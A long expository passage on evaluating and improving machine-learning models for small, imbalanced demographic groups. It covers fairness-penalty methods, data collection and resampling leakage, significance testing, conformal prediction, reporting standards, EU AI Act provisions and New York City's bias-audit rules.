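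Other methods add a penalty for differences between groups to the ordinary loss. FairDRO, the method from Jung and colleagues whose results on the Adult data appeared earlier, does this through weights. Group DRO compares the losses of all the cells together, so if group A's negatives have the highest loss, it gives them more weight and may leave a gap between groups among positives. FairDRO compares losses only between cells with the same label, such as group B's positives and group A's positives.

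With two groups, the weights for each label simplify to (1 + √ρ)/2 for the group with the higher loss and (1 − √ρ)/2 for the other. The developer chooses ρ, and at ρ = 0.25 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Minimising this weighted loss is the same as minimising the average of the two groups' losses plus a penalty proportional to the gap between them.

In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) divide a network's internal features into one part that predicts the label and another that absorbs information about the sensitive attribute. The network's last layer uses only the first part. To test the method under imbalance, they resampled CelebA so that one sex made up 5% of the training images and predicted whether annotators had labelled a face attractive.

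| 95/5 training split | Gap in share predicted positive | Gap in sensitivity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.0 points | 42.4 points | 84.1% |
| FairSplit | 18.2 points | 1.8 points | 80.7% |

An adversarial method, similar in idea to the one tested earlier on the Adult data, scored about the same as ordinary training on every fairness measure. A simpler penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and sex did almost as well as FairSplit, narrowing the first gap to 19.4 points. The test supports such penalties when a group is a small share of the data, but it doesn't show whether they work when the group has few positives, because CelebA is so large that 5% of the training images probably still means thousands of faces.

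With few positives, a penalty can respond to noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes penalising only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. Its measure, the *significant excess*, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. For sensitivity in group B, the always-no model's interval runs from −0.80 to about −0.5, so its significant excess is about 0.5. The screening model's interval runs from −0.32 to +0.14, so its significant excess is 0.

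The training method, SAFER, applies a smooth version of this rule. For each group, it calculates how much better two separate sensitivities explain the counts than one shared sensitivity does. It then penalises the gap between the two sensitivities mainly where that gap exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. SAFER also counts decisions near the threshold instead of averaging raw probabilities. If every patient in group A scored 0.51 and every patient in group B scored 0.49, the average probabilities would differ by only 0.02, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would find all of group A's patients and none of group B's.

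On the German Credit data, with 500 training cases and 32 overlapping groups that averaged 11 positives each, almost no gap was significant. SAFER kept the log loss at about 0.53 even with a heavy penalty. Without the significance rule, the same penalty raised it to about 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a probability of 50%. At settings that at least halved the average significant excess, SAFER had the lowest log loss of the methods compared on all five data sets. Its lead was clear on Adult (0.383 against 0.411 for a plain penalty) and negligible on German Credit (0.535 against 0.536).

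The rule has a serious drawback for group B. If the model found 6 of the group's 10 training patients, compared with 80% of group A's, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors wide and attract almost no penalty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that real disparities in small groups can go uncorrected. Sagawa and colleagues' C/√*n* adjustment instead assumes that a small cell is probably doing worse than it appears. SAFER suits a developer who has hundreds of overlapping groups and no reason to suspect that the model fails any particular one. A developer who already has evidence that the model fails women over 80 should act on it without waiting for the gap to become statistically significant.

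### Levelling down

FairDRO's formula allows levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. When ρ is above 1, the better-served group's weight becomes negative, and training rewards the model for making more mistakes on that group. At ρ = 4, the worse-served group's weight is 1.5 and the better-served group's is −0.5. On the Adult data, as reported earlier, FairDRO narrowed the gap without helping the worst-served group.

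One alternative is Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the gap between groups. Harming group A does not in itself lower group B's loss, so the objective does not reward it. Group A can still be harmed as a side effect when the model cannot fit all groups well. On Waterbirds, when Sagawa and colleagues raised the group-adjustment constant C from 2 to 4, the smaller cells improved and the larger ones got worse.

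Another reply is that the original accuracy was not worth keeping. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that when labels reflect past discrimination, a model that reproduces them perfectly can be both accurate and unfair. This argument is persuasive when the labels are hiring decisions or attractiveness ratings, but weak when they are diagnoses confirmed by a laboratory test.

The choice of criterion can make the harm unavoidable. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates must total at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in the share of people flagged. In the running example, the base rates differ by 25 points. Flagging 31% of group B, as the screening model does in group A, would mean flagging 62 people, at least 52 of them healthy. In an experiment that varied only the base-rate gap, the loss in average precision from FairSplit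 rose from 0.9 points at a gap of 5 to 6.7 at a gap of 45. Equal sensitivity does not conflict with different base rates in this way.

Reweighting to help group B can do more harm than good when the group is this small. At best, the reweighted model would find 10 more patients in group B. If its sensitivity in group A fell by one percentage point, it would miss 29 more patients there. With equal cell weights, this result still counts as an improvement, because a mistake on one group B patient weighs as much as mistakes on 294 group A patients. A developer can avoid the added misses in group A by keeping the original model there and using the reweighted one only in group B, as Afrose and colleagues did with their duplicated data, if the law allows a separate model for the group.

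## Collecting more data, and acting when there is not enough

Every remedy so far reuses the same 10 group B patients. Estimating the group's sensitivity to within about 10 points requires 62 patients, so an evaluator needs 52 more. The evaluator can find them in three ways.

| Design | People to add | Group B positives gained | Group B negatives gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole population | 52,000 | 52 | 988 |
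| Random sample of group B | 1,040 | 52 | 988 |
| Group B members already diagnosed | 52 | 52 | 0 |

The gains in the first two rows are averages. Reaching 52 positives with 90% certainty by sampling only group B takes about 1,230 people.

If testing one person costs $100, the first design costs $5.2 million and the second $104,000. The first also yields about 15,300 positives from group A, which already has plenty. The second design needs a list of group B's members. Most patient registers can supply one if the group is defined by age or sex, but if it is defined by ethnicity, a recruiter might have to question 52,000 people to find 1,040 to test. The third design uses diagnoses a hospital has already made, so it needs no new tests, and the main work is getting permission and retrieving the records.

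### The bias in a sample of known patients

Adding 52 patients known to have the illness to group B's 200 people raises the group's apparent base rate from 5% to 24.6%, and the screening model's apparent precision from 0.30 to 0.72. Weighting each of the 62 positives by 10/62, or about 0.16, corrects this by bringing the weighted true positives back to 8, against 19 false alarms. If the developer also trains on these patients and the model uses group membership, its predicted odds of illness in group B will be about 6.2 times too high. Dividing those odds by 6.2 corrects them.

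The weights are only as accurate as the base rate used to compute them. Ten positives among 200 people give a 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.0% for the base rate, so the screening model's precision could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.44. Adding known patients does not narrow that range. Sampling 1,040 more members of group B would narrow the base rate interval to about 3.9% to 6.4%.

Diagnosed patients also tend to be unrepresentative. Suppose half of group B's patients have obvious symptoms and the model finds 95% of them, while the other half have mild symptoms and it finds 65%. Its true sensitivity is 80%. If 90% of the diagnosed patients have obvious symptoms, the model will appear to find 92%. Weighting by severity corrects this if the records include severity and some mild cases, but it cannot account for a kind of patient who is never diagnosed.

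### Training or evaluation

Suppose the model finds about 80% of the positive cases in group B. If all 52 new positives go into the test set, the interval for sensitivity narrows from 0.49–0.94 to 0.69–0.89. If half go into training instead, the interval is 0.65–0.90, and the number of group B positives in the training data rises from 10 to 36. The loss of precision is modest, so the choice depends on whether the extra training cases would help. Evaluation should come first for a group this small, because 10 test cases are too few to tell whether retraining worked. Once the test set is large enough, a learning curve can show whether further cases should go into training.

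Training on more cases from a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a fixed number of images or texts while raising one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

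Their explanation is that a group needs its own data when the model represents its members differently from other people with the same label. They measure this with the *total variation distance* between the two sets of representations, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, changing only the mix of groups in the fine-tuning data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A small share of the earlier training data, poor initial results and skewed labels were all unreliable signs that a group would benefit from more data.

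The distance is hard to estimate for a group like B because small samples make it look larger than it is. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

The sex ratio mattered more in a study of skin cancer. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built seven training sets ranging from all male to all female, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. They trained models on each set with five random seeds and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. When men were the majority in training, the ordinary model ranked lesions better for men than for women. When the sexes were balanced or women were the majority, it did about equally well for both. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the pattern was weaker on two outside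 data sets.

For age, however, even when 35% of the training patients were over 80, the model ranked lesions least accurately in that group and most accurately in patients aged 50 or under. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer. If so, more photographs of women over 80 would help less than a different kind of measurement.

### Dividing a budget between groups

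Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's expected loss as

loss = σ² × *n*_g^(−p) + τ² × *n*^(−q) + δ,

where *n*_g is the number of training cases from the group and *n* is the total. The first term falls only with the group's own data and the second with anyone's, while δ is the floor, as in the learning curve described earlier. One more case from a group lowers the overall loss by an amount proportional to γσ² × *n*_g^(−p−1), where γ is the group's share of the population. The best division of a fixed budget makes this gain equal for all groups, so each group's share of the data should be proportional to

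(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

If groups A and B have the same σ and *p* is 1, the shares are proportional to √0.98 and √0.02, so group B should supply 12.5% of the training data instead of 2%. In a training set of 10,000, that is 1,250 people, with about 62 positives. If *p* is 0.5, group B's share is 7%. Allocating data this way minimises the average loss over the whole population, so over-representing a small group can be worthwhile even for a developer who cares only about the average.

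Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in five data sets. Overall loss hardly changed across the middle range of mixes, while the loss in each group often changed a lot. A developer can therefore often adjust the mix to help one group without raising overall loss much. Reweighting and Group DRO helped most when a group was nearly absent from the data, but they helped less than a good mix did.

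The formula assumes that *p* is the same in every group, but the fitted curves did not support this assumption. For women in the Adult income data, the estimated *p* was only 0.018, so doubling the number of women would shrink the first term by about 1%.

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a pilot sample could guide later collection. They fitted the curves to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then chose the mix with the lowest forecast loss for the worse-served genre. On average, this mix gave that genre a lower loss than either equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall loss. But when the new training set had 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilot samples, and a pilot with 10 positives would give far less stable recommendations.

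Adaptive sampling does not require a forecast. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) measure each group's loss on its own fixed comparison set, draw the next training case from the group with the highest loss, update the model and repeat. For models such as logistic regression, they prove that the highest group loss approaches the lowest achievable value, apart from an error that depends on the size of the smallest comparison set. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) studies the same problem under a fixed sampling budget.

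When labels are rare, whether the method helps depends on the choice of loss. A model that only predicts each group's base rate has a much lower log loss in group B than in group A, so the procedure would spend the whole budget on group A. The developer has to compare losses among positives only, and group B's comparison set has 10. The procedure can also spend the entire budget on a group that is hard for any model, and Abernethy and colleagues suggest mixing in cases from the whole population to limit this.

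### Adding another hospital's data

Often the only extra patients are at another hospital. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied models that predict death in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, training on 1,500 patients from each and testing on 400. In the cases they highlight, the effect of adding one hospital's data on another's AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.01.

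One study chose sources of extra data by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and treating hospitals it confused as similar. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model transferred.

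Choosing hospitals by similarity score did not reliably protect small groups. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at the other. The second hospital's 2,529 records include only 42 Black patients and 48 patients in the "other" category. A test set of 400 would contain about seven of the former and eight of the latter, so one or two patients could account for the drop.

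In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) did a follow-up analysis by race. They added 1,000 patients from a second hospital to 1,000 from the first, with and without recalibrating the model afterwards. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of second hospital.

| Patients | Best | Median | Worst | Best, recalibrated | Median, recalibrated | Worst, recalibrated |
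|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Neither the number of patients from a group, the group's share of the added data, nor the similarity of its patients predicted the gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that data selection and recalibration work best together, but in the worst case recalibration helped only white patients.

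They recommend the source that brings the percentage of a group that is flagged closest to the group's base rate. This rule has the same weakness as accuracy. In group B, where the base rate is 5%, the always-no model flags 0% and the screening model flags 13.5%, so the rule would select the always-no model even though it identifies no positive cases.

Extra data can also teach a model the wrong signal. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding an outside data set lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of tasks, and in 51% when the total amount of training data stayed the same. The risk is especially high in the design that recruits known patients. If 52 of group B's 62 positives come from one specialist clinic and all the group's negatives come from elsewhere, a model can learn to recognise the clinic's equipment or record-keeping. The developer should also recruit healthy people from that clinic.

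### Missing records, consent and the law

To find group B, a developer needs to know who belongs to it. In one of the outside data sets that Raumanns and colleagues used, 804 of 2,298 records had no entry for sex.

Wrong entries can do more damage than missing ones. If clerks recorded 1% of group A as group B, 98 people from group A would be added to group B's 200 real members. At group A's base rate, about 29 of the 98 would be ill, compared with 10 of the real members. If a model found 80% of the illnesses among the misrecorded people and none among the real members, its measured sensitivity for the recorded group B would be 0.60.

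Rolf and colleagues caution that collecting data from specific groups can burden them with surveillance or bypass their consent. Even with consent, people who decline may differ from those who agree, so the cases collected may again be untypical of the group.

EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds. Age and sex are not special categories, so for women over 80 the sensitive data is the diagnosis. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

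The EU has since amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A new Article 4a now provides the legal basis for this processing and still allows it only as an exception, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Commission had proposed giving the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and describes the change as an extension of the earlier legal basis. As of December 2026, developers should therefore start from Article 4a instead of the 2024 wording of Article 10(5).

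The amendments also postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so developers gain the permission before those obligations apply. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, argues that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The EU's data protection bodies raised concerns about the same provision in January 2026, while it was still a proposal.

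### Groups that will stay small

If a clinic sees 200 members of group B a year, collecting 52 more positives takes about five years. For some groups, such as people with a rare combination of attributes, the clinic may never collect enough.

An evaluator can pool the small group with a similar one. Like the shrunken estimates described earlier, a pooled figure can hide a failure, so the evaluator should choose a group in which the illness looks similar and still report the small group's own count.

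Another option is to refer the group's cases to people. Examining everyone in group B is better than flagging nobody only if missing a patient is more than 19 times as bad as examining one unnecessarily. Having a clinician read the 200 records first would be cheaper, but the clinician can miss the same patients as the model, particularly if past underdiagnosis shaped the training labels.

Many systems refer a case for human review only when the model is uncertain, usually when the probability is near one half. This fails in a skewed group. If a model gives everyone in group B a 2% risk, it appears confident about all of them, and the system refers nobody. The referral rule should use group membership, or how unusual the record is, as well as the probability.

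The developer can also make the system withhold predictions for the group. Staff must then follow their usual procedure, and the software must not display a missing prediction as "no". Withholding predictions on the hardest cases can raise a model's measured performance, so an evaluator should report how many of the group's patients received no prediction, along with the model's sensitivity among those who did receive one.

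### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. A common version has four steps:

1. Set aside calibration cases that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each one a misfit score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. For a target of 90%, sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
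4. For a new person, include every label whose misfit score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new people come from the same population as the calibration cases, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. This share is called the *coverage*. For a yes-or-no question, a set containing both labels can trigger a referral.

The guarantee does little for group B's patients, because a method that gave everyone in the group the set "no" would have 95% coverage there without covering a single patient. A separate cut-off for group B's positives fixes this in principle. With only 10 positives, though, the rule for 90% coverage picks the highest score, so the cut-off depends on the one patient the model fits worst. With 8 or fewer, no finite cut-off guarantees 90% coverage, and every set in the group has to include "yes". A 95% target needs at least 19 positives.

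*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested coverage by group on a Pew survey of 4,591 US adults. The models predicted, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative people expected AI's impact to be. Rafe and Das divided respondents into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the test on 100 random splits. The table gives results for their strongest model, with a coverage target of 90%.

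| Cut-offs | Overall coverage | Average labels per set | Average gap between best- and worst-covered group | Range of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90.5% | 3.24 | 13.5 points | 86.7%–92.3% |
| One per group | 90.8% | 3.28 | 14.7 points | 89.7%–93.5% |
| One per group, shrunk towards the overall cut-off | 90.6% | 3.25 | 13.3 points | 89.5%–92.9% |

A single cut-off met the overall coverage target, but coverage for Black college graduates averaged 86.7%. Rafe and Das conclude that separate cut-offs are not a reliable fix, because they enlarged both the prediction sets and the average gap.

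Separate cut-offs look better in the last column. Averaged over the 100 splits, they raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5% and narrowed the range across groups. The gap within a single split is largely noise, since test groups of these sizes would produce a gap of roughly 10 points by chance even if true coverage were 90% in every group. But a real organisation has only one calibration sample, and a cut-off based on 32 people may be far off. Shrinking the cut-offs is the better compromise for groups of this size, although it gives up the formal guarantee.

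### When not to deploy

A developer should not let a negative result from the model end the investigation of a group B member unless there is evidence that the model does at least as well as current practice. Suppose doctors already find 60% of the group's patients. The screening model found 8 of 10, but the confidence interval for that rate starts at 49%, so the model could be worse than the doctors. If the model only adds examinations to what doctors already do, a miss leaves the patient no worse off, and the main risk is harm from false alarms.

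The clinic could instead run the model on group B without acting on its output, and compare its predictions with doctors' diagnoses. This provides the missing evidence only if doctors test people regardless of what the model predicted. If they test only those it flagged, the patients it missed will never enter the data.

Deploying the model for group A alone is acceptable as long as group B keeps its existing care. If the clinic would cut that care because the model had taken over most of the work, group B needs a funded alternative before the model is used for anyone.

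## Testing whether a remedy worked and reporting the result

Suppose the screening model is the product of a remedy. The developer's earlier model found 5 of group B's 10 patients with 6 false alarms, and the new one finds 8 with 19. The improvement could be real, but it could also come from test information leaking into training, or from luck. The following order of work prevents leakage and makes luck easier to judge:

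1. Before seeing any results, write down the main metric, here sensitivity in group B, and the largest acceptable loss elsewhere.
2. Split the people into training, validation and test sets, with all of one person's records in the same set.
3. Resample, reweight or add synthetic cases in the training set only. Leave the other two sets at their natural base rate.
4. Train the old and new models on the same people, several times each with different random seeds.
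5. Score both models on the same test people, once.

If a developer has only 10 group B patients, a single split leaves two or three for testing. With cross-validation, the developer instead divides all the patients into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has been tested, repeating step 3 inside each round. Every patient, including all 10 in group B, then gets a prediction from a model that did not train on them.

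Repeating training with different random seeds matters because two runs of the same method can give different predictions for the same example, as they did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The developer can average each patient's result over the runs, but 10 runs on the same 10 patients still provide evidence about only 10 patients.

### How resampling before the split leaks test cases

If a developer balances group B's labels by oversampling, each of the 10 patients appears 19 times. If the developer then holds out a random fifth of the records, almost every held-out copy of a patient has an identical copy in the training set, so the model can score well by memorising those 10 people. SMOTE leaks test data less directly, because a synthetic patient in the training set may be interpolated between a test patient and another patient. Some synthetic patients also end up in the test set.

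Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, used pure noise, where the correct AUROC is 0.50, to measure the effect of oversampling before cross-validation. They simulated 1,000 cases with 10% positives and trained classification trees. The AUROC was 0.50 when they oversampled inside cross-validation and 0.80 when they oversampled first. With 100 cases, 10 of them positive, oversampling first inflated the AUROC by 0.40, and applying SMOTE first inflated it by 0.11 to 0.29, depending on how many synthetic cases they added. On real gene measurements from 286 breast cancer patients, the AUROC for predicting relapse was 0.54 with SMOTE inside cross-validation and 0.91 with SMOTE first.

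Undersampling before cross-validation did not inflate AUROC, because it creates no copies that could leak between training and test folds. But it raised F1 on the noise data from 0.17 to 0.50, because half the cases in the test folds were then positive. The test set should therefore keep its natural base rate even when nothing leaks.

Published research contains the same mistake. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined studies that predicted preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a public data set of 300 pregnancies, 38 of them preterm. They rebuilt eleven studies that had reported near-perfect results and could approach the published figures only by oversampling before the split. When they oversampled after the split, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.62, whereas one study had reported 0.99.

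*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) criticises earlier audits for confusing where the developer resampled with whether resampling was worth doing. The preterm-birth results let us answer these questions separately. Correct oversampling raised AUROC in all eleven cases, usually by a few points, whereas misplaced oversampling raised it by 30 points or more.

The damage from resampling before the split varies with the data. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, it inflated accuracy by 7 to 9 points and macro F1 by 0.14 to 0.17. But *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models* reports 93.8% accuracy with SMOTE before the split and 95.7% with SMOTE after it. This does not show that applying SMOTE before the split is harmless, because doing so put synthetic cases in the validation set, while the validation set for the other order kept the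 original mix of labels.

Readers often cannot tell whether a paper resampled its data before or after splitting it. Among 71 papers that proposed new methods, Intharah and colleagues found 34 that reported resampling only the training data and 36 that did not specify. The remaining paper had apparently oversampled the whole data set before splitting it, judging by its reported counts.

Even without resampling, data from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets when that person has several records. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30% to 50%.

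### Testing the change in sensitivity

Both models scored the same 10 patients, so the comparison should be paired. Five patients were found by both models and two by neither, so these seven don't help show which model is better. The evidence comes from the other three, whom only the new model found.

The *exact McNemar test* measures how surprising those three disagreements are. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would favour either one with probability one half, so the chance of all three favouring the new model would be (1/2)³, or 0.125. Doubling this, to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction, gives p = 0.25.

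Four changes in one direction would give a p-value of 0.125, five would give 0.0625 and six would give 0.031. To get below 0.05, the new model would therefore have to find at least six patients that the earlier model missed, and miss none that it found. If the new model missed one of those, it would have to find eight. The earlier model missed only five of group B's patients, so even a perfect remedy could not have produced a significant result on this test set.

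An evaluator can use a *paired bootstrap* to compare two models on metrics such as precision or AUROC, which are not counts of right and wrong answers on one cell. The evaluator randomly redraws the test set many times, scores both models on each redraw, and reports the middle 95% of the differences.

The paired bootstrap gives an interval of 0 to 0.60 for the gain in sensitivity in group B. The lower end is misleading because the new model found every patient in the sample whom the old one found, so no bootstrap draw can show a loss. The new model could well miss some future patients whom the old one would have found. A bootstrap on 10 people is not grounds for rejecting the exact test's result.

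### When the test cannot decide

It is accurate to report that the new model found three more patients and missed none that the old model had found, but that three is too few to rule out chance. The p-value of 0.25 doesn't show that the remedy failed. If the remedy finds an extra 30% of patients and loses none, a test with 25 positives has about an 80% chance of reaching significance. At group B's base rate, getting 25 positives means testing 500 people.

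The developer may have to choose a model before then. The new model finds three more patients but raises 13 more false alarms, so on these figures it is better if missing a patient is more than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A remedy that addresses a diagnosed cause, such as a threshold that was clearly too high, also deserves more confidence than one that happened to win a comparison. If follow-up tests are cheap and safe, it seems reasonable to adopt the new model provisionally while collecting more cases.

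### Choosing among many models

Three extra patients are even weaker evidence of improvement if the developer tried many models and kept the best. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true sensitivity of 0.60 and make independent mistakes on 10 validation positives. The best will find 8.7 of the 10 on average, and 9 or more about 61% of the time. On new patients it will find 60% of positives on average, like the others. Real candidates share training data and make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. But trying 20 models is not unusual, and the duplication method described earlier produces that many for every group.

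An untouched test set exposes the inflation only the first time it is used. A developer who sees a disappointing result, adjusts the model and tests again is using the test set for selection. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this *multi-test leakage*. With few positives, it is safer to compare a handful of candidates chosen in advance and treat those whose results differ by only one or two patients as tied. The developer can then choose the tied candidate that changes the original model least. The report should state how many candidates the developer tried.

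### False alarms, calibration and other groups

A remedy's harms are often easier to detect than its benefit. If the new model raises 13 false alarms among group B's 190 negatives that the old model did not, and removes none of the old model's false alarms, the McNemar test gives p = 0.0002. A developer who relied on significance alone would conclude that the remedy had a proven harm and no proven benefit. That difference in significance arises because the group has many more negatives than positives, and it is little guide to which effect matters more.

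Suppose that in group A, the new model finds 40 patients whom the old one missed but misses 48 whom the old one found. The net loss is 8 patients, with a 95% interval from a loss of 26 to a gain of 10. If the developer had set the acceptable loss at one percentage point, or 29 patients, the new model would pass. With a limit of half a point, or 15 patients, the result would be inconclusive. Acceptable losses are best stated as numbers of people, because even a one-point limit allows a loss almost three times as large as the total number of patients in group B. A narrower gap between the groups does not justify the new model if it comes from levelling down, meaning that the better-served group does worse.

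Calibration needs to be checked separately in each group, especially after resampling. If the new model's predicted probabilities for group B add up to 40 but only 10 people in the group are ill, a threshold of 0.10 no longer corresponds to a 10% risk.

### A reporting table

The table shows the screening model's results with Wilson intervals. The threshold is based on counting one missed patient as being as bad as nine false alarms. The last column adds an invented subgroup of 30 people within group B.

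| | Group A | Group B | Subgroup of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,800 | 200 | 30 |
| Positives, negatives | 2,940, 6,860 | 10, 190 | 1, 29 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Majority baseline | 70.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Positives found | 2,352 | 8 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.80 (0.49–0.94) | 1.00 (0.21–1.00) |
| False alarms | 686 | 19 | 2 |
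| Specificity | 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) | 0.93 (0.78–0.98) |
| Change in positives found | 40 gained, 48 lost | 3 gained, 0 lost (p = 0.25) | too few to compare |
| Can the data judge sensitivity? | Yes | Only roughly | No |

Below the table, the developer should state how many models and seeds the comparison involved, which data were resampled, and how the predicted number of positives in each group compares with the actual number.

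### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical research already has a standard that covers much of this. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate prediction models. It asks authors to:

- say why and how they corrected for class imbalance, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards;
- explain how they chose any threshold;
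- give the number of participants and of outcome events in each analysis;
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The checklist does not include the majority baseline or a rule for subgroups with few events. It also covers how a study is reported, not how it is done. A paper that openly described oversampling before the split could satisfy the item on class imbalance, even though, according to the statement's glossary, training and evaluation data should not share participants.

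STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations on health data, deals with an earlier stage. It recommends that publishers of data sets document who is represented and who is missing, and that users of the data examine how a model performs in groups at risk of harm.

### Leaving small groups out

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is the *impact ratio*, a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, allows an auditor to leave a category out of these calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion, and the summary must still give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

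The city's own example shows why an auditor might want to exclude a small group. In it, 7 of 17 Native American women were selected, giving them an impact ratio of 0.789. That is below four-fifths, a common US rule of thumb for possible discrimination. If one more woman had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.90. Publishing the ratio alone could therefore make a fair tool look biased or a biased one look fair. Mufson, Moss and Lamm note in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023) that the exclusion is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

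However, a percentage is the wrong test of whether a group is too small. In a data set of 100,000 applicants, the rule lets an auditor exclude a category of 1,900 people, which is enough for a precise estimate. In the city's second example, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to keep categories of four people. Group B makes up exactly 2% of the running example, so an auditor could not exclude it, but could if it had one member fewer. The rule also ignores how many positives a group has. That fits a law whose audits measure who gets selected and not whether the selection was correct, but the rule would be a poor model for medical audits.

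Leaving groups out also removes the pressure to learn more about them. The groups most often left out will be the smallest ethnic minorities and the combinations of sex and ethnicity. In the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, urged the city to pay specific attention to people who belong to more than one marginalised group. Merging small categories is not a reliable solution. Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, points out that the merged category may still be too small and can make bias against one of the merged groups harder to find.

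A better option is to pool data from several employers or, when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, to use test data. The rules allow both, according to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an unofficial copy of the text, but they do not define how much historical data is enough.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the law was still in effect in August 2026, but a state audit in December 2025 found that the city had no effective system for enforcing it.

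The strongest argument for excluding small groups applies only to verdicts. An auditor has good reason to withhold a ratio or a finding of fairness when a group has only one positive case, but no good reason to withhold the counts unless they could identify someone. Counts from several small audits can be combined later, and a regulator who sees a group reported as "too few to judge" year after year has a reason to demand more data.
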